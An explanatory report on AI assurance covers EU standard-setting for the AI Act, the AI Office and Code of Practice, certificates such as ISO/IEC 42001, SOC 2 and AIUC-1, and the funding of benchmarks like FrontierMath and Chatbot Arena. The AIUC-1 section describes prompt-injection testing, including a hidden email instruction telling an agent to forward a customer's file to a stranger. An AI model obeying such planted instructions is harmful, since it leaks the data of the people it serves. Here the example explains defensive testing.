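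### How harmonised standards are written

The Act leaves many of its requirements vague. A provider must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level and use sufficiently representative data, but the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure representativeness. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. A provider that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Providers can comply in other ways, but they then have to prove compliance without that presumption.

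The EU has used this division of labour since 1985, mostly for physical safety. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination, according to researchers cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). Writing a test for whether a hiring tool treats people fairly is much harder than writing one for whether a toy catches fire, and a standard may prescribe steps for finding bias without limiting how much may remain. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could "tick all the boxes" while the harm was still there.

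The European Commission starts the process by requesting standards, as it described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. It first sent the request in 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the Act, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021.

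Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the drafts and try to reach consensus. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies vote on the result. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they don't vote or write the text. The Commission then reviews each standard and decides whether to cite it. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the reference.

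For earlier laws, the Commission often paid outside consultants to check draft standards. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that these included Ernst & Young, which has representatives on JTC 21 and clients in the industry. The Commission decided to review the AI standards with its own staff instead. In February 2025 about a dozen officials read all the drafts and found problems with their structure, their scope and the level of detail in their technical requirements.

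The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. When it replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not cited any for the Act and said it was "aware and concerned by the delay". Part of the delay came from a dispute over reusing international standards. Experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and that the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose because it deals with risks to the organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act covers.

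Some interviewees suspected that large companies were delaying the standards on purpose, but they offered no direct evidence, and turning a legal duty into something a tester can measure is slow anyway. The late standards helped to postpone the law itself, since the Omnibus lists them as another reason for the amendment. A company that prefers later regulation therefore has little to lose when the committee runs late.

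### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, compiled its own list, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who said they took part or were named by others as participants. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

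The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) partly accepted this account. It acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" but defended this as natural for highly technical standards. It also reported more than 200 registered experts, so the campaigners had missed at least a quarter of them.

A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that a task group of JTC 21 had launched in March 2025. In their own reply, which the Commission attached, the standards bodies described their efforts to inform the public and did not dispute the campaigners' count.

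The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. Consultants may have described themselves as independents in the questionnaire, and counting them that way in the campaigners' list would reduce its corporate share from 55% to 38%. The list could also be skewed, because people who want business from AI standards have more reason to advertise their role on LinkedIn. If the committee had exactly 200 members, including all 143 on the list, companies and consultancies could make up anywhere from 39% to 68% of it, depending on who the other 57 were. The true share can't be determined from either count while the members' identities and employers remain secret.

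The number of seats is also a poor measure of influence. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to "have the same line manager". An officer of one national AI committee said about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 4% of the French committee's members as coming from civil society, and two of the British committee's 89.

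Much of this is due to cost. Employers generally pay for their experts' time, and participants also have to cover travel and national membership fees. A large company can assign somebody to the work for years, while a charity may struggle to send one person to the meetings. The process also takes a long time to learn, and one non-profit expert waited nine months to get access to the documents.

The EU partly funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but these grants cover standards of every kind. The four organisations have no vote, though they have some influence over the drafts. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has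 experts in all the working groups. The European Commission argued that more people with expertise in law and fundamental rights take part in this work than in work on other product safety laws.

In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, propose taking politically contested questions away from the standards bodies. The Commission would instead oversee these rules as "common specifications", which the Act already allows. This would give the public an identifiable institution to hold responsible. However, the Commission would need to find technical knowledge that now comes largely from industry, and companies could lobby it instead of the standards bodies. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the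 finished standards proved inadequate.

### Public access to the standards

Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, and CEN and CENELEC restrict the circulation of drafts. Their code of conduct also limits what participants may reveal about one another's identity and employer. Even the European Commission cannot look up who employs the experts. It told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

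In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission considers that the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only after it appears in the Official Journal. On that reading, people protected by a hiring standard could read it for free once it takes effect, but would find it harder to learn who had argued for a weaker version.

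Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In an April 2026 letter, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had taken no position on documents about the drafting process (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how to do so.

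The Ombudsman's decision supports the Commission's conduct but does not resolve the main complaint. The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private. The Commission had already rejected the campaigners' main proposal, which was to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the standards bodies. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that this requirement would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

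### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The notified bodies have no role in this. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, require access to a model, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

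The Omnibus widened the Office's responsibilities. The Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from another company in its group, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission becomes responsible for that assessment. A frontier developer that used its own model to build the stadium face-recognition system might therefore have to deal with the Commission, while a smaller competitor would hire a notified body.

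These tasks require many specialists. The Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that figure included people who work on funding research and promoting AI. Five of the seven officials who follow JTC 21 come from the unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. In the Omnibus, lawmakers called on the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the budget is decided separately. The Office can also buy outside help, and it has a contract with the non-profit evaluator METR.

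Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while Meta declined to sign. Corporate Europe Observatory had criticised the drafting process for letting developers meet the chairs in workshops closed to other participants. The final text nevertheless asks for more outside testing than the Act requires for most high-risk systems.

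The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. For each serious risk a developer must assess, such as help with making biological weapons, both the developer's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model. The independent evaluators need expertise in that risk and suitable information security, and the developer must give them enough access, information and time.

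The Code lets a developer go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

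Both exceptions are defensible, because a slightly changed model may not need a full new examination and there are few qualified evaluators. But the developer initially decides whether two models are similar enough, and it chooses the evaluators or concludes that none is suitable. A company that offers poor terms or too little time could find that no evaluator accepts. The AI Office can question the company's explanation, but the company has to explain itself only to the Office, because the Code requires it to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

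### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The EU's use of notified bodies has already failed badly in medicine. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants. The implants carried the CE marking, and their notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group that PIP had appointed in 1997.

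TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality management system and examined the implants' design documents, but it had not certified the contents of each implant. Its auditors made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. They neither tested the implants nor inspected the business records that might have shown which silicone PIP was buying. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before inspections. TÜV Rheinland argued that it was also a victim of the fraud and had done everything the law required.

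Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. In its *Schmitt* judgment of February 2017, the court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court added that the system exists to protect patients, but left national law to determine whether patients can claim damages from a negligent notified body. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim four months later.

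French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. By then, more than a decade after the fraud was discovered, there were still disputes about who should receive compensation and how much.

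A provider could deceive an assessor of AI in much the same way, by submitting a well-documented model for examination and selling a different one, or by leaving its worst test results out of the file. The AI Act gives a notified body the power to test the product that customers receive, which could expose the deception. The Act also provides for periodic audits, but it does not expressly require surprise visits, which, after the scandal, the EU made compulsory for notified bodies that assess medical devices. Under the reasoning in *Schmitt*, a notified body may meet its duty by relying on the provider's file until something makes it suspicious. No notified body would examine the CV-ranking program, so a rejected applicant would have no assessor to sue.

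## Certificates that companies buy: ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Outside a few regulated uses, no law requires an outside examination of an AI product, but many companies pay for one because their customers ask. A bank choosing a chatbot might ask the seller for a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and for a SOC 2 report, in which accountants assess the controls over a company's information systems. Since 2025 it has also been able to ask for an AIUC-1 certificate, which covers a particular AI agent (a system that acts on its own, for instance by issuing refunds or looking up records).

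### Who checks the certifier

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the seller hires a certification firm. A national accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks the firm by reviewing its files and watching some of its audits. The accreditation bodies inspect one another under an international arrangement, long run by the International Accreditation Forum, so that a buyer in Japan can rely on a certificate from a firm that ANAB has accredited.

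Every organisation above the seller in this chain earns money from the organisations it is supposed to discipline. The seller pays the certification firm, the certification firm pays the accreditation body, and the accreditation body pays dues to the international association. The association can suspend an accreditation body, the accreditation body can withdraw a firm's accreditation, and the firm can withdraw the seller's certificate. The conflict of interest is probably worst for certification firms, because a seller can easily move to another one, whereas each EU country has only one national accreditation body.

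Accreditation is also voluntary, so a firm that no accreditation body has inspected can still sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A careful buyer therefore looks for an accreditation body's mark.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard requires an organisation to run an "AI management system", a set of policies, responsibilities and routines for its work with AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for it. The organisation must list the risks its AI creates, decide how to treat them, assess how its systems could affect people, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and incident reporting. The organisation records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it uses and why it leaves any out.

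The standard does not set a pass mark for a model. Suppose the chatbot's seller decides that one wrong answer in every 50 conversations about loans is tolerable. It writes down its reasons, tests each new version against that limit and follows up complaints. An auditor could properly certify this company, but would fail a competitor that keeps no records of its decisions, even if its chatbot errs only once in 10,000 conversations.

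The certificate still has some value. An organisation that really follows the standard is more likely to notice that a manager has waived pre-release tests, and an auditor who asks for the release records might notice too. But the auditor samples these records at intervals. According to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, the certificates last three years, with a lighter "surveillance" audit each year. A seller may replace its model several times in that period.

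### Rules for the auditors

ISO published rules for AI auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, after certification firms had begun to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that the new market needed specific criteria for auditors' competence. The rules add to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. That standard already forbids those firms to sell consultancy on such systems.

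ISO (2025) devotes about three pages of the new standard to specific technical competence and five to a compulsory annex on audit time, followed by worked examples. Certification firms generally charge by the day, so without a minimum audit time, a firm could win clients by offering a shorter audit. Other clauses cover conflicts of interest, remote audits, complaints, and when a firm must suspend or withdraw a certificate. An accreditation body can enforce these rules only on accredited certification firms.

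### Automation Anywhere's certificate

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells software for automating office work, received a three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the certification firm A-LIGN on 21 October 2025. The scope statement in A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) covers all the AI-based products Automation Anywhere delivers to customers, including its AI agents, its own models and the models it rents through Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

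The scope also has limits that a buyer could easily miss. It refers to products hosted in cloud environments that Automation Anywhere manages, so a customer that runs the software on its own servers may be outside it. The certificate lists only one site, the San Jose headquarters. It includes the development and security teams there in full, but marks senior management, legal and several other departments as "restricted inclusions".

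A-LIGN audited how Automation Anywhere manages all this, and the certificate states that it "shall in no way imply" that the company's products are certified. The company may not put the certification mark on a product. The certificate does not show which evidence the auditors examined, what faults they found or which controls the company left out. The excluded controls would appear in the statement of applicability, but the certificate gives only that document's version number and date.

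Even less of Anthropic's certificate is public. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard's name and version and a date, but no scope, auditor or findings. Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance* names the certifier as Schellman, an American assessment firm. Anthropic offers copies of its compliance documents on request.

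### SOC 2 reports

Anthropic also has SOC 2 reports for its commercial products. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria for these examinations, and only licensed accountants can carry them out. All SOC 2 reports cover security, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of processing. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the company's controls on a given date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

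For example, a company might have a rule that departing employees lose access to its systems within a day. In a Type I examination, the accountant would establish that the rule exists and could work. In a Type II examination, the accountant would sample the people who left during the period and check when each account closed. The report describes the test and any exceptions, so a customer learns more from it than from an ISO certificate. Companies usually share these reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential.

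Accountants who do careless work can lose their licence from the state board of accountancy, and firms must undergo periodic peer review. Even so, *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from RISCPoint, a compliance firm with services to sell, compares the state of the market with the mistakes that destroyed Enron's auditor. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist with less commercial interest in the matter, raises a similar concern in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, which describes promises of "fast and easy" audits as a threat to the credibility of SOC reports. The AICPA is revising the criteria, according to Umesh (2026) in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, and the Journal of Accountancy gives the deadline for comments as mid-January 2027.

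The bigger problem for a buyer of AI is that SOC reports focus on IT controls and do not validate a model's accuracy or check it for bias, as the accounting firm Sensiba points out in *AI Accuracy*. A chatbot on a secure server could still give wrong loan rates all year. Sensiba sells another kind of report to fill this gap, but its description of the gap is correct.

### AIUC-1 and its tests of agents

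The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in mid-2025. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that one founder, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee and another, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of the non-profit evaluator METR. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was among the first investors. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026.

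AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. The seller chooses an auditor that AIUC has accredited. According to Zeltser, the auditor collects evidence about the controls and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate.

The tests are meant to make the agent misbehave. In a "prompt injection" test, for example, the tester checks whether the agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email it reads, such as one to forward a customer's file to a stranger. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from Mindgard, which sells tests of this kind, puts the number of scenarios at more than 5,000. Human testers also try attacks that take several steps.

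Mindgard adds that many of the 5,000 scenarios are variants of the same attacks, so a clean result is weaker evidence than 5,000 independent clean trials would be. At 95% confidence, that many independent clean trials would rule out failure rates above about 0.06%. If the scenarios were variants of only 50 techniques, and the agent responded the same way to every variant of a technique, a clean result would rule out only rates above about 6%.

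An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. This is an improvement on an annual audit, because agents and attacks change quickly. But Mindgard found no published procedure for handling an agent that fails a retest, so buyers cannot tell how long a failing agent would keep its certificate. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", and the seller decides which of its agents to submit.

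| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How an organisation manages AI | Controls over information systems | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| Who chooses and pays the assessor | The client | The client | The client chooses the auditor, but AIUC always runs the tests |
| Who can withdraw the assessor's recognition | An accreditation body, if the firm is accredited | State boards of accountancy | AIUC, for the auditors; no outside body accredits AIUC |
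| What outsiders can usually read | The certificate | The report, on request and in confidence | A register entry, and whatever the seller chooses to share |

AIUC-1 has spread quickly for a voluntary certificate. KPMG has had one of its agents certified and lists the coding tool Cursor and the legal assistant Harvey among the other holders. KPMG has also joined the consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders that helps shape the standard. Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November.

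In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. A bank would learn from one package whether the chatbot's seller guards its servers and whether the chatbot resists attack. Licensed, peer-reviewed accountants carry out the SOC 2 examination, but the bank still has to trust AIUC for the tests of the chatbot.

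### Insurance as a check on the assessor

An insurer has to pay when a client's product fails, whereas an ordinary auditor collects the same fee either way. AIUC's founders argue that having to pay gives them a reason to test honestly. Kvist told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", and compared AIUC with the insurers behind crash tests for cars and safety tests for electrical appliances. Agents that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

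An invented example shows the incentive. Suppose a policy costs $50,000 a year and pays up to $5 million. A well-built agent has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and a badly built one has a 2% chance. Expected claims are $10,000 a year for the good agent and $100,000 for the bad one. An insurer that sells both policies at the same price gains an average of $40,000 a year on the first and loses $50,000 on the second, so it will pay for tests that can distinguish good agents from bad ones.

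According to Mindgard, though, a licensed insurer carries this risk by issuing the policy and paying the claims, while AIUC sets the price and earns a commission, possibly with a bonus if claims are low. In the example, a 20% commission would bring AIUC $10,000 from either agent, while the insurer would lose $60,000 on the bad one. A bonus would bring AIUC's interests closer to the insurer's, and an insurer that kept losing money would presumably end the partnership. Both incentives matter, but they are weaker than the founders' comparison with traditional insurers suggests.

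Companies can also buy the certificate without the insurance. If an uninsured agent fails, AIUC's reputation suffers but it loses no commission. If the agent is insured, the insurer has no financial reason to care about losses above the policy's limit or harms the policy excludes. Neely reports AIUC's premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. With a $5 million limit, the insurer would pay a fortieth of that loss. The first policy, which AIUC arranged for the voice-software company ElevenLabs, covers financial loss from false answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). A policy like that might not cover the harm to a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects.

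AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and earns commission on the policies. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. More certificates mean more potential insurance customers, so AIUC gains in the short run from a standard that most applicants can pass. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and contributed to the 2008 financial crisis by inflating their ratings. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC's founders themselves modelled the standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies. In response to such criticism, the founders say that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly.

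Separating the roles would remove some of the conflict. An outside accreditation body could inspect AIUC's tests, or the licensed insurer could commission its own tests. But this would slow revisions to the standard, which AIUC now updates every quarter.

### The assessors' own view of independence

In the White House accord of September 2026, AI developers committed to bringing in outside assessors. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, set out the profession's position in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She objects that the accord does not define who is qualified or what independence requires. A developer could agree a narrow scope with a friendly firm and present the favourable report as a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work, and warns that a firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped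 design the controls it is assessing.

Schellman sells these services, as the article discloses, and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Desai also praises the AICPA–AIUC offering as "a promising step", and Schellman, as an accredited AIUC-1 auditor, stands to earn fees from it. The proposed reforms would still be useful because they would expose hidden conflicts and keep out unqualified assessors, but the client would continue to choose and pay the firm that judges it. In Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, the firm said it wanted to be "a true partner" to the organisations it certifies, which is a natural aim for a business but could make it harder to judge them independently.

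### Whether certified products fail less often

The case for these certificates rests mostly on how they should work. Neither Zeltser nor Mindgard gives failure rates for agents with an AIUC-1 certificate or compares them with agents that lack one. A raw comparison could mislead, because companies that volunteer for a certificate may already have been more careful.

AIUC will learn something from insurance claims, but mainly about certified agents, so it will lack a comparison group. It could still check whether agents that barely passed its tests cause more claims than those that passed easily. If they do not, the tests are measuring the wrong things. AIUC could also publish how many agents fail each quarterly retest, so that buyers would at least know whether any fail.

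## Who pays for the public scoreboards: FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

A bank that doubts a seller's certificates can look up, for free, how the model behind the chatbot ranks on a public scoreboard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite one such scoreboard, Chatbot Arena, when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes how it also affects which companies investors fund. The EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks as one way to decide whether a general-purpose model is capable enough to face extra duties.

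Benchmark makers do assurance work, but nobody licenses them. An accountant needs a licence to issue a SOC 2 report, and a notified body needs a designation. Anyone can publish a ranking of AI models, decide what it measures and sell services to the companies whose models it ranks.

### What Epoch AI built for OpenAI

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that measures progress in AI, announced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Its core is a set of 300 new problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a retrospective by one of the contributing mathematicians, places them between advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. In May 2025 Epoch flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write harder problems, and a top tier of 50 short research projects followed. Every answer must be a single exact number, typically a long one, so that a computer can grade it and a model is unlikely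 to guess it. But a correct final answer does not show that the model reasoned soundly, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out.

Epoch kept the FrontierMath problems secret so that developers could not train models on them. Leading models solved fewer than 2% at first. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3, an unreleased model that solved just over 25%, as Fortune (2025) reported. On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

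A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding in January 2025. Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still putting together as a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before the o3 demonstration.

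Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew none of this. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or use online editors, to prevent leaks. Some knew that an AI company was paying, but not which one. In a reply to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder and its access to the data. Epoch's later statement says that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract required secrecy only about OpenAI's name and the terms of its access. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was involved, but did not.

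Besiroglu called this a mistake and said that openness with the mathematicians should have been "a non-negotiable part" of the deal. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly.

### What OpenAI could do with the problems

Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Several commenters asked for it in writing, though one contributing mathematician doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept even a written promise.

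A ban on training would also not stop a developer from using the problems to choose its training methods. Suppose a developer builds forty small experimental models, each with a different change to the training method. It runs all forty on the benchmark, keeps the changes that raise the score and starts again. The problems never enter the training data, but the final model results from hundreds of decisions that the developer used the benchmark to make. A competitor without the problems would have to wait for Epoch to test its finished models.

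Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this or broke its promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch later could not reproduce the score. In September 2025 the best score it had recorded was 24.83%, by the newer GPT-5, with o3 in fifth place. The discrepancy is weak evidence against OpenAI, because the public version of o3 may have differed from the one demonstrated, and a company can raise a score by giving its model more computing time for each problem.

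The held-out set is a sensible but fairly imprecise safeguard. Suppose a model solves about a quarter of the problems and the 50 held-out ones are as hard as the other 250. Chance can easily produce a gap of several points between the two groups. The held-out score would have to be about 13 points lower, roughly 12% against 25%, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A smaller advantage from having seen the solutions could go unnoticed. OpenAI also receives the text of the held-out problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

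### Epoch's tests and finances since then

Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) republishes Epoch's results with a note that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch has also shown that it can test a company's product without revealing the questions. In 2026 it evaluated Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, on FrontierMath's hardest tier. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or about 48%, a record at the time. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 62%. The score is also not fully comparable with those of earlier models, because the test did not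 use Epoch's usual set-up, which limits how much text a model can generate.

An audit then found errors in 42% of the original problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The corrected version, released in June 2026, has 338 problems. Every model's score rose, but the ranking hardly changed. Buyers who used the original scores to pick the best model were therefore little affected, but anyone relying on the percentages underestimated every model. The errors probably went uncorrected for longer because outside mathematicians were not allowed to see the problems.

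The corrected results also count against the suspicion that OpenAI had bought first place, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the hardest tier with 88%.

Epoch AI now publishes a list of its funders and clients. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $47.8 million is about 96% of the listed donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch's work for OpenAI includes the original benchmark and, in 2026, the audit of its data. Epoch has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI and advised the EU's AI Office, which regulates all three companies.

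The list gives no amounts for these engagements, so readers cannot work out how much of Epoch's income comes from companies whose models it tests. One commenter on the LessWrong post used job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. However, the estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI commissioned. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners and charges at least as much as industry consultants do. On the same page, it discloses that it invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio.

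### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because visitors write the requests, there is no fixed set of questions to leak. Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023.

The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. On the scale familiar from chess, if models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is:

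P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has a rating of 1,500 and B has 1,400, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win about 64% of the votes. With a ten-point lead, A should win 51.4%, a difference few users would notice. The organisers estimate all the ratings together by finding the set that best fits the votes.

A vote records which answer a visitor preferred. A visitor who asks about a loan may well prefer a clear, friendly answer with the wrong interest rate to a correct answer that is badly written. The bank could therefore learn from the Arena whether customers are likely to enjoy a chatbot, but not how often it misleads them.

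### Private tests and the best of ten scores

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused the Arena of favouring a few large developers. Several of its authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. The paper drew on about two million votes, cast between January 2024 and April 2025, on 243 models from 42 developers.

The main finding of "The Leaderboard Illusion" was that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period covered by the paper's data. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

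Testing several copies of a model and publishing only the best score inflates ratings even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,300, and each copy receives 500 votes against equally strong opponents. The measured ratings will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. A single copy has a 16% chance of scoring at least 16 points too high, but the chance that at least one of ten copies does so is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. The best of the ten scores will average about 1,324.

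| Identical copies tested | Average overstatement of the best score | Chance that the best score is at least 16 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 16% |
| 3 | 13 points | 40% |
| 10 | 24 points | 82% |
| 27 | 31 points | 99% |

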